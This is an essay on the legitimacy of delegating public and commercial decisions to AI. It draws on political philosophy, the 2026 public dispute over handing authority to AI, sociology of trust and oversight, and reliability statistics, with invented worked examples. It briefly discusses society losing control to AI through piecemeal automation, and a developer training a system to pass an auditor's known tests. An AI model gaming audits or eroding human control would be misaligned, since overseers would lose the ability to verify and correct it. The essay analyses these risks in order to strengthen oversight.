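Reuben Binns applied public reason to automated decisions. In his example, a bank's scoring system refuses a customer a loan, and the bank defends the refusal by citing the system's past success. The customer doubts that past success is a good guide. If the bank's standards settle the dispute, accountability is only a formality, but if the customer's standards do, anyone can block even an accurate and fair system. Binns argues that the bank must justify its system in terms that all reasonable people could accept, about both facts and values. The same requirement applies to people who object to a decision. For example, tenants who lose an advantage because a landlord's software no longer favours their religion can't object on grounds that others could share.

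Binns starts from the rights of the person a decision affects, while Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from what the powerful owe the whole political community. He defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who cannot do the same in return. Software concentrates this power. Before tools like COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict reoffending, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

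On Lazar's account, to govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. A government agency that uses AI in its administrative work is therefore governing with it. Governing power needs procedural legitimacy and proper authority, and under Lazar's publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that it has both. They can do so only if those in power explain their decisions. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view, the explanation must cover the decision rules and also show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

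Citizens who can't tell a proper use of power from an abuse won't know when to resist, so they have good reason to demand an explanation of what makes their government legitimate. This holds even if, in the abstract, a government can be legitimate without ordinary citizens being able to tell that it is.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", tends to limit both participation and understanding. He considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, and was not confident that either would work. Officials who insist on software that people can follow may have to give up some of the benefits of a better system, but with the better system, a caseworker may remain formally in charge while understanding little of what she approves.

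More recent work has extended the warning to correct decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies undermine the state's right to govern through law when they automate in ways that weaken reason-giving, participation, documentation and appeals. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly holds that a technically sound arrangement can be illegitimate if those in authority cannot justify it, answer for it or be corrected when they are wrong. Neither argument implies that a benefits agency must keep a caseworker on every claim, but the agency does have to preserve what caseworkers provided, which may have included a person with whom claimants could dispute a decision.

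### Justifying a policy and justifying a decision

Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a week. Specialists review a large sample and find that caseworkers were wrong about 8 per cent of the time and the AI system only 3 per cent. The agency says this justifies letting the system decide alone. But the specialists also find that the system does badly with conditions that vary from day to day, such as multiple sclerosis. The invented figures below show the expected number of wrong decisions each week under three policies.

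| Type of claim | Claims per week | Caseworkers decide all | System decides all | Caseworkers decide variable conditions, system decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable conditions | 500 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| All other conditions | 9,500 | 760 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 300 | 140 |

Letting the system decide everything would prevent 500 errors a week, but it would also raise the error rate for people with variable conditions from 8 to 40 per cent. They can reasonably reject the lower average error rate as a justification, especially since the mixed policy makes fewer errors overall and leaves them no worse off than before. The agency might answer that keeping caseworkers costs money, which is a reasonable concern for taxpayers. It would then have to explain why the saving is worth 160 more wrong decisions a week, all of them about people with these conditions. Asking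 the agency to justify its policy publicly has improved the policy, which would not have happened if the agency had published only the overall error rate.

Now suppose the agency adopts the mixed policy and explains it well, and the system refuses a claim from a woman with a back injury. She may agree that the system is the best available way to decide such claims and still not know why it refused hers. Perhaps it misread a scan, or treated an old address as evidence that she lives with a carer. The agency expects about 100 errors a week in claims like hers, but its justification for the policy gives her no way to find out whether her refusal is one of them.

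Speeding fines work similarly. The legislature has already argued for the speed limit, so the police don't have to do so on every ticket. But the ticket gives the time, place and recorded speed, so that a driver who was elsewhere can contest it. The benefits agency could likewise defend the policy of delegation once, in public, and give each refused claimant the facts and the rule behind the refusal. For approvals, which claimants rarely contest, it could keep simpler records for auditors, since taxpayers have an interest in mistaken payments.

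A criminal case shows what happens when a person gets little explanation of a decision about them. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report that used COMPAS. A proprietary algorithm used inputs such as prior arrests, employment and criminal associates to produce bar charts that presented Loomis as a high risk for reoffending. A general argument for using risk scores in court could not explain how these facts had combined in his own score. COMPAS at least only advised a judge, who still had to pass sentence, whereas the benefits system would make the decision itself.

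It is also unclear what counts as the reason for an AI system's decision. Lazar distinguishes explaining what caused a decision from giving the reasons that justify it. The agency's software could write a letter giving sound reasons from the medical file even though the claimant's postcode tipped the decision. An appeal tribunal can check the letter against the file and the law, and reverse the decision if the stated reasons fail. To detect the postcode's influence, auditors would have to change the postcode on many test claims and see whether the decisions changed. The agency needs both checks, because appeals protect individuals and audits protect the community.

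### Whether citizens must authorise the decision

Even a complete set of reasons for handing over decisions may not make the handover legitimate. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out a definition on which a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. If legitimacy depends on the process, a series of good results cannot create it.

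Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, develops this into an objection to rule by AI, even an excellent one. He starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with legislatures of about 300 randomly chosen citizens, each dealing with a single issue. Guerrero argues that these legislatures would be more responsive to the public and govern better. Slater replies that if responsiveness and good government were all that mattered, an AI might do better still. He imagines one called Landru, which gathers everyone's wishes and writes policies that people generally agree are far better than those of politicians. Politicians first adopt its proposals and then become an expensive formality, until a referendum hands all policy to Landru.

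Slater assumes that Landru works, and argues that the public would still lack autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-government. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant arranges meetings and orders furniture without permission. The employer may feel wronged even if she would have made the same choices. If she had given the assistant broad permission, she would not have that complaint, but she might still feel that the decisions were not really hers. In Slater's view, a society must be responsible for the shape of its own life, and it cannot be if it merely receives the policies it would have chosen.

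The natural reply is that citizens could authorise the delegation itself, as they already do with human officials. For disability benefits, voters elect a legislature, the legislature makes the rules, and caseworkers apply them to individual claims. If this chain can authorise a caseworker, it is hard to see why it could never authorise an AI system that applies the same rules.

Slater considers a version of this reply in which citizens hold "approval elections" on whether to keep Landru. He does not say how often they would need to vote, but argues a single vote would not be enough, because self-government extends over time. The public must also be informed about the reasons for policies, so Slater thinks authorisation requires explainable AI. Not everyone has to understand the explanation directly, since some people can explain it to others. He suggests that AI could draft laws for the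 public to approve, much as a citizens' assembly in Ireland set the question for a referendum on abortion.

This kind of authorisation also has to be revocable, but the right to revoke it can become unusable. Suppose each caseworker in the benefits agency can decide 40 claims a week, so the 10,000 weekly claims take 250 caseworkers. Under the mixed policy, the agency needs only 13, for the claims about variable conditions. If the legislature ended the delegation after five years, those 13 could decide 520 claims a week and the other 9,480 would wait. The legislature would therefore keep the delegation whatever it thought of the system. For revocation to remain possible, the agency would have to keep trained staff in reserve, or a second system it could switch to, and count this as part of the cost of automation.

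With those conditions, I think the reply answers the objection for a benefits agency, which works within rules that other people make and can change. It is much weaker for Landru. Citizens who have left all policy to a machine for fifty years may no longer have the knowledge, parties or officials they would need to take back control, and we could then learn little from their approval.

### The dispute over handing authority to AI

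The argument about "Handoverism" in November 2026 brought these questions into public view. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed sources who said that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should hand over some of their decisions to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Proponents compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

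An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills's sources are evidence that some employees hold the view, but they do not show how many do or that the company has adopted it. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that where lives and safety are at stake, society will really want to hand decisions to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

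Executives at rival companies had already objected to such a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Nash reported in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if AI cured cancer but people lost all agency, control and voice in the future. Altman's objection is close to Slater's, since both hold that good results do not make up for losing a say.

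Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report. In his post, Amodei defended an earlier comment about autonomous weapons but did not address the February remark about life-critical cases.

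Amodei's main defence was that his critics had confused governing a society with completing a task. He opposes handing governance to AI. He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Automation could save many lives, but he would consider limiting AI that builds its successors with little supervision, and slowing deployment where people need time to adapt to losing jobs. He also urged caution about relying on AI for research into AI safety, and said that people may prefer to keep some activities for themselves. On this reading, the February remark could be about tasks like emergency braking, which would make it consistent with his denial.

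He added that rival companies build similar products while repeating slogans about human control. Castro likewise observes that the executives' positions may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. The executives all reject AI government in principle and sell systems that do more work on their own. The dispute is therefore more about which delegated tasks would amount to ruling than about whether AI should rule.

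The benefits agency shows why that is hard to answer. Deciding claims looks like a task in Amodei's terms, but in Lazar's it is governing, because a government agency is enforcing norms on people. Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone who cannot walk fifty metres "reliably". The system has to decide whether that includes a man who can do it three days a week. If 250 caseworkers answer differently, the question stays open and someone may eventually raise it in parliament, but a single system that gives everyone the same answer has in effect made a rule. Amodei's distinction could still hold if ministers or legislators settled such questions and the system applied their answers. The agency would then need a way to notice when the system was settling one by itself.

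A society could also lose control without handing over its government. In OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives his personal view of how this could happen. He imagines a firm whose AI systems research, negotiate and manufacture better than people can. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to withdraw. If the same happens across the economy, people lose their primacy through a long series of commercial decisions, each of which might look like automating a task. No public body would have authorised the result, and it would not be obvious which delegation to revoke.

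On 30 November Altman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. He would relax them as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal resembles graduated autonomy for a whole society, and it does not specify whose confidence would count. Altman said that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. Amodei, who has proposed legislation for AI developers, wrote that no single decision-maker should determine which tasks to automate, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers will each make some of the choices.

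Critics reply that the companies have already made the most important choice themselves. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Its example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans how to revise Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its models to follow. Anthropic decided whether and how to use the answers. By Slater's standard, consulting the participants did not amount to authorisation, because they could not have refused the project or ended it later.

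## How societies come to trust experts and machines they cannot check

A legislature may authorise a benefits agency to let an AI system decide claims, but hardly any of the people affected could check the system themselves. Airline passengers are already in this position, since they board aircraft without inspecting them and would learn little if they tried. Shapiro (1987) observed in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* that people also can't test the lifts they ride in, the skyscrapers they enter or the drugs they swallow.

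Few people would call the passenger careless, even though she checked less than the manager, who had 300 refunds reviewed before relaxing supervision. Sociologists have several explanations of why her trust might be reasonable.

### Acting without checking everything

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust lets people act when there are too many possible futures to examine. In *Trust and Power*, he wrote that someone with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning. Air travel also depends on this kind of trust, since a passenger who took every possible failure seriously would not fly.

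In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence by whether a person sees an alternative. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter trust the babysitter, because they could have stayed home and will regret their choice if the evening goes badly. People who go for a walk without considering that a car might leave the road have confidence, and if a car hits them they will blame something other than their own decision. Luhmann thought that taking part in the economy or in politics requires confidence more than trust, since nobody can really opt out.

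On this distinction, a manager who stops reviewing refunds trusts the refund agent, while a claimant who depends on the benefits agency's system has at most confidence in it. A claimant who loses that confidence will probably keep claiming, unhappily, so heavy use of a public AI system is poor evidence that people think well of it. Where people have a choice, Luhmann expected them to give up some activities when they lose trust. His example was wealthy Brazilians who invested in superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry, which gave everyone less reason for confidence in the economy. He feared a vicious circle of declining trust and confidence, but noted that people often trust their own bank or doctor while distrusting banks or state medicine in general.

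In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Anthony Giddens described expert systems, which are bodies of organised technical knowledge, such as aviation or medicine, that people depend on without mastering. People meet these systems at "access points", through representatives such as doctors and cabin crew. The crew's practised cheerfulness reassures passengers about an industry they can't see. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) draws on Giddens and later writers to explain this "facework", the conduct by which representatives turn trust in a person into trust in a system. But a crew's cheerfulness is weak evidence that the plane is safe, so facework can also sustain trust in a system that no longer deserves it.

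In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, Lynne Zucker identified three sources of trust: past dealings, shared characteristics such as family background or ethnicity, and institutions such as professional licensing. Shapiro credits her with showing how migration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms weakened trust based on past dealings. Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker, proposed that different degrees of uncertainty call for different sources of trust (*Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty*, 2017).

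AI weakens two of these sources of trust. Past dealings with a product are a weaker reason to trust it once the developer replaces the model behind it. Shared characteristics are easy to imitate, since an agent can pick up a customer's dialect without having had the upbringing that the dialect normally indicates. People then have to rely more on institutions. Möllering (2005) points out in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* that people who rely on institutions as a reason to trust others must also trust the institutions, and he holds that this always involves a leap of faith.

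### Distrust built into institutions

That leap may be more reasonable when institutions are designed on the assumption that people will fail. John Braithwaite's example is the jury, which has twelve members partly because any one of them might be corrupt. Piotr Sztompka described a paradox of democracy, in which people can trust a government more readily because elections, courts and separated powers are all based on distrust of those who govern. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) applies both writers' ideas to AI. On this view, individual citizens don't need to be suspicious because suspicion is built into their institutions.

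This helps to explain the passenger's trust. Suppose an airline replaces a sound aircraft with one that has a cracked wing. Warranted trust should vary with the condition of the aircraft, but hers does not, because she would board either one. If inspectors ground the cracked aircraft, however, she cannot board it. Her trust is really in the inspection system, and it is warranted only if she would learn that the inspectors had become lax and would then trust them less. To learn this, she needs people who publicise failures, such as accident investigators and journalists.

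Liability can have a similar effect. The ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice gave other customers a reason to check less, because an airline that pays for its software's mistakes has a motive to find them first. When a retailer stops approving an AI agent's refunds one by one, some of the supervision moves to courts and auditors. That supervision is lost if they have no access to the agent's decisions or nobody to examine them.

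Laux extends this distrust to the people who oversee AI. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision as it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards through audits or appeals. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles for designing their roles, mainly in public institutions. The table applies them to the benefits agency.

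| Principle | What the agency might do | Difficulty that Laux identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish tests of whether its reviewers catch errors | People may disagree about which decisions are fair |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate auditors, so that they need not please the agency to keep its business | New auditors have less experience of the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several reviewers decide doubtful claims together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
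| Limited competence of institutions | Let separate bodies run the system, audit it and hear appeals | It is hard to justify moving power to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants appeal and go to court | Claimants need information to know that oversight failed |
| Transparency | Disclose how oversight works and any AI that assists it | Laypeople must be able to understand the disclosure |

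Laux is more confident that these principles will improve overseers' incentives than that they will make overseers more competent. For example, an auditor with no incentive to favor the agency may still not understand its software.

Auditors also have limited capacity to check decisions. Under the mixed policy described earlier, the system decides 9,500 claims a week and gets about 100 wrong. An auditor who rechecks a random 1 per cent reads 95 claims and can expect to find about one error. Over many weeks the auditor may learn from these samples that the policy is failing, but most individual mistakes will stand unless claimants appeal.

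### Who guards the guardians

Inspectors, auditors and insurers also need to be trustworthy. Shapiro calls them guardians of trust, and argues that the public is as vulnerable to them as to the experts they watch. These guardians know more than the people they protect and work largely out of sight. One of her examples is credit rating agencies, which assess how safe it is to lend to a company. Most are paid by the companies they rate. Two decades later, during the financial crisis, rating agencies had to downgrade thousands of mortgage securities they had given top ratings.

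Anyone appointed to watch the guardians must also be trusted. Shapiro observes that people sometimes respond to a failure of trust by placing even more trust in others, as when a cheated investor pays a new adviser to choose advisers.

Extra guardians are still useful if they do not all miss the same things. Suppose an AI system has 100 faults, and the developer's tests find 70 of them. If an outside auditor also finds 70 per cent, independently of which ones the developer found, about nine faults would remain undetected. If the auditor only reads the developer's test reports, all 30 faults that the developer missed would remain. Laux favours several oversight bodies with comparable technical skill, so that they can check one another. That would reduce the number of faults they all miss only if the bodies used different methods and gathered some of their own data.

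Audits had spread through British public life by 1997, when the accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* that auditors often inspect an organisation's control systems instead of its work. Such audits can become a ritual that reassures people without showing whether the work is any good. The exhausted refund reviewer would pass one because each of her approvals has her name and the time on it.

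Such a ritual can still affect what people believe. Laux cites an experiment by Aoki which suggests that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved in its decisions (is "in the loop"). Hearing this does not tell them whether the human catches errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the question of whether the oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems could induce unwarranted trust. The Act also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer who knows about the bias may still rely too much on the machine when there are 400 proposals to read.

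In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argued that some forms of accountability do harm. Teachers and doctors who must document everything for inspectors, she said, have less time for pupils and patients, and learn to pursue whatever the inspectors measure. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which independent people who understand the work judge its quality and professionals keep some room to govern themselves.

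O'Neill's point about measurement applies to AI agents, though her objection about professional morale does not, since an agent has no morale to damage. A developer who knows which tests an auditor will run can train a system to pass them, and an agency's remaining caseworkers may spend much of their time filling in oversight forms.

O'Neill also argued that the aim should be more trustworthiness, along with evidence that helps people place their trust well. She thought more trust was the wrong aim because it would help swindlers as much as honest people. AI policy often emphasises increasing trust instead. Laux notes that the EU wants citizens to trust AI, partly because they are then more likely to use it. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, criticise policy and academic writing that treats trust as a commodity. They attribute this treatment to the need for a trusting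 population whose data companies and governments can harvest. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust can be a healthy part of using AI.

### Regulators, explanations and friendly software

Knowles and Richards argue that most research on trust in AI wrongly focuses on users who study a particular system and decide whether to adopt it. Most people are subject, often unknowingly, to AI that somebody else chose, and they could not assess every such system even if they had the expertise. Instead, they can trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", the rules that govern companies' use of AI and the bodies that enforce them.

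Knowles and Richards think the public needs to know that someone with the right skills can examine AI systems and has the authority to act on the findings. Developers would keep documentation written for external auditors. Regulators would build up something like case law about which systems were trustworthy, and announce when they had stopped a harmful one. Knowles and Richards think explaining to the public how AI works internally could even reduce trust, by implying that each person is responsible for checking the systems.

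This need not conflict with the duty to explain decisions that Binns and Lazar defend, because a refused claimant can contest a decision without understanding machine learning. Knowles and Richards agree that the public should be able to challenge AI systems, and they welcome lawsuits as a way to develop norms. They differ from Lazar on how far citizens should defer to experts. Lazar wants the community to be able to determine for itself that those in power have proper authority, and a regulator's approval does not establish that. Knowles and Richards base their claim that weak regulation causes public distrust on theory and earlier research, without a survey or experiment of their own.

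In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) expects people to treat AI more as a friend than as an institution. He contrasts asking a friend to deliver a package with paying the post office to do it. We trust the friend's character, but the post office only needs to be reliable, and laws and technology help to make it so. Companies profit when customers confuse these two kinds of trust, and Schneier argues that AI will increase the confusion because it talks like a person while a company controls what it does. In Giddens's terms, the representative at the access point is now a machine, and its manner is even weaker evidence about the organisation than a flight attendant's. A warm, familiar-sounding assistant may recommend a hotel because the hotel paid its developer.

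Schneier's remedy is to regulate the organisations that control AI. He would require them to act in their clients' interests, as doctors and lawyers must, and would have public bodies build their own AI models. He says that AI systems lack agency and that a human is always responsible for what they do, though he allows that this may change. His proposal does not depend on that claim, because a law can make a retailer pay for its AI refund agent's mistakes even if no employee chose any of the steps that led to them.

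*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) says users would need evidence at three levels that an assistant and its developer are competent and aligned. Competence means being able to do what users expect, and alignment means acting in line with users' values and interests. An assistant that books flights flawlessly but favours airlines that pay its developer is competent but not aligned.

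The first is the design of the assistant. Developers should test it and how people respond to it before release, and monitor it afterwards. Manzini and colleagues do not think this can be enough, because large models behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee everything users will ask. Assistants acting for different people may also interfere with each other, for instance when they compete for the same concert tickets.

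A developer can give evidence of its practices by publishing its method for managing risks, releasing detailed documentation and setting up test teams independent of those building the product. Such evidence can replace some of the trust users would otherwise need. But companies have commercial reasons to present themselves well, and Manzini and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of betrayed trust. They also note that signing up to a commitment can immediately benefit a company's reputation, while breaking it often has few consequences.

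They therefore add outside governance, in which regulators, auditors and professional bodies verify what companies claim and give users a way to seek redress. This level has a gap too, because if one company builds a model and another turns it into an assistant, it may be unclear which of them should answer for a mistake. The authors all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so their conclusion that developers' own assurances may not be enough is inconvenient for their employer.

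For the refund agent, evidence about design would include its results on a varied set of test complaints, and evidence about company practice would include whether the retailer rewards managers for refusing refunds. An outside auditor could reopen a sample of closed cases and contact the customers, which might reveal that some had given up on valid claims. Manzini and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough, so the retailer still would not know whether to raise the limit from $500 to $1,000.

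### What would count against these theories

Stated loosely, these theories can explain almost anything. If a regulator fines an AI company, a supporter of the theories can credit the enforcement if public trust rises and blame the offence if it falls. The theories are testable only when someone predicts the result in advance.

Luhmann's distinction implies that people who lose faith in an AI system will keep using it unless they have an alternative, in which case they will leave. Evidence against this would include distrustful shoppers staying with a shop's AI refund agent even though a similar shop nearby offered human staff at no extra cost.

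The theory of institutionalised distrust predicts that people can safely check less when courts, audits and liability are strong. If a government made companies liable for their AI agents' mistakes, and users then checked less but suffered more uncorrected errors, that would be evidence against the theory. Comparing countries would be a weak test, because the causation could run either way. Researchers would learn more by comparing similar places before and after only one of them changed its law.

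Researchers could test Knowles and Richards's claim by telling some people how a benefits system works, telling others that an independent auditor can shut it down, and comparing how much each group trusts the system. If the explanation raised trust more, that would count against the claim. A third group could be told about an auditor with an impressive name but no powers. If that group trusted the system as much as the group told about the real auditor, official approval would be raising trust without making it warranted.

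Power's critique implies that a clean audit is weak evidence of good work. An inspector could test this by planting known errors among the claims at many benefits offices and recording how many each office caught. If offices with clean audits caught far more errors than offices with poor audits, the results would reflect real differences in the offices' work, and the agency would have better grounds for letting audits replace some of its own checks.

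## What a record of good behaviour can prove

An AI system's track record can be summarised by two numbers, the trials and the failures. An inspector gets the same two numbers by planting errors in benefit claims and counting how many an office catches. Overseers would most like to see a long record with no failures, but even a system with such a record may have a failure rate that matters. Statisticians can work out how high that rate might be.

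### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has completed *n* tasks without a mistake. Let *f* be its true failure rate, meaning the chance that it gets any given task wrong. Assume that this chance never changes and that tasks are independent. The chances then multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task, so the agent gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject failure rates that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

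(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *nf* ≈ 3 and

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths. It works well when *n* is above about 30.

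After 3,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, a retailer with 2,000 refunds a day would see two failures a day, and a developer whose agent does a million tasks a day across all its customers would see 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean tasks can't rule out one this high.

The 95 per cent in this calculation means that an agent with a failure rate above one in 1,000 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. It is not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below one in 1,000, which also depends on how likely such a low rate was before anyone tested the agent.

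The record must also include only checked tasks, because a mistake that nobody checks for is recorded as a success. An agent that does a million tasks a day finishes 3,000 in under five minutes, but an employee who spends two minutes checking each one needs 100 hours.

### When failures are rare and serious

A bound of one in 1,000 may be good enough for overpaid refunds, which cost little. For failures that kill people, the same arithmetic requires a much longer record. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

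That is the easiest case because it assumes no fatal crashes, and real cars will have some. The table shows how much farther testers must drive to estimate the rate or show an improvement, and how much less driving they need for ordinary crashes.

| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
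| The true rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20 per cent better than human drivers', with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They also pointed out that the death rate for human drivers, the benchmark for these cars, changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be less safe than them by the end.

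The problem is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That limit is not extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They asked what someone with no other information should believe about software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that the software will run for another *t* hours without failing is

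*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and only a 10 per cent chance of another nine thousand. For even odds of a billion more clean hours, testers would first have to observe a billion, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody starts from complete ignorance, so they also calculated how confident an observer would have to be before testing began. Suppose the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it passes a 1,000-hour test. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

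Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system, by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent faults first, and some large systems contain many faults that each cause an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An AI agent's correction rate may also fall quickly in its first months because reviewers have dealt with the common mistakes, so the fall is little evidence about the rare ones.

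### Adding what is known beforehand

The rule of three uses only the record, which can make it far too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new one had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new dye at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old risk. But doctors had reason to expect the two dyes to be similar. A Bayesian analysis includes this expectation as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the record. With a prior centred on the old risk, Winkler and colleagues estimated a 0.022 per cent chance that the next patient would react.

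The difficulty is choosing the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that when there are no failures, even priors that statisticians regard as neutral lead to very different answers. An assessor who must supply a complete set of probabilities is likely to make some of them up.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a system meets an ambitious engineering goal. They then use the prior that leads to the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit these beliefs.

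Suppose the refund agent's developers aimed for one failure in 100,000 tasks, and the retailer wants to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. In the worst case for a clean record, the agent's true failure rate is either exactly one in 100,000 or exactly one in 1,000. A clean task is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so each one raises the odds of that rate by about 0.1 per cent. A retailer who starts 90 per cent confident that the agent met its goal needs about 750 clean tasks to reach 95 per cent, while one who starts only 10 per cent confident needs about 5,200. The rule of three would require 3,000 in both cases.

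Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied a conservative statistical method to self-driving cars, where the goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The lower figure is sound only if the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify separately. The advantage of starting out confident also disappears if people die. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while the classical one requires 5 billion. No number of miles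 without a death can support a claim stronger than the original goal.

The confidence that is missing at the start can matter more than the claim itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a regulator who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is

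0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong. Making the claim ten times stronger would change nothing, whereas clean operation gradually reduces the doubt. Strigini (2025) added in a talk that engineers often have evidence for a weaker backup claim, which limits how bad things can be if the main claim fails.

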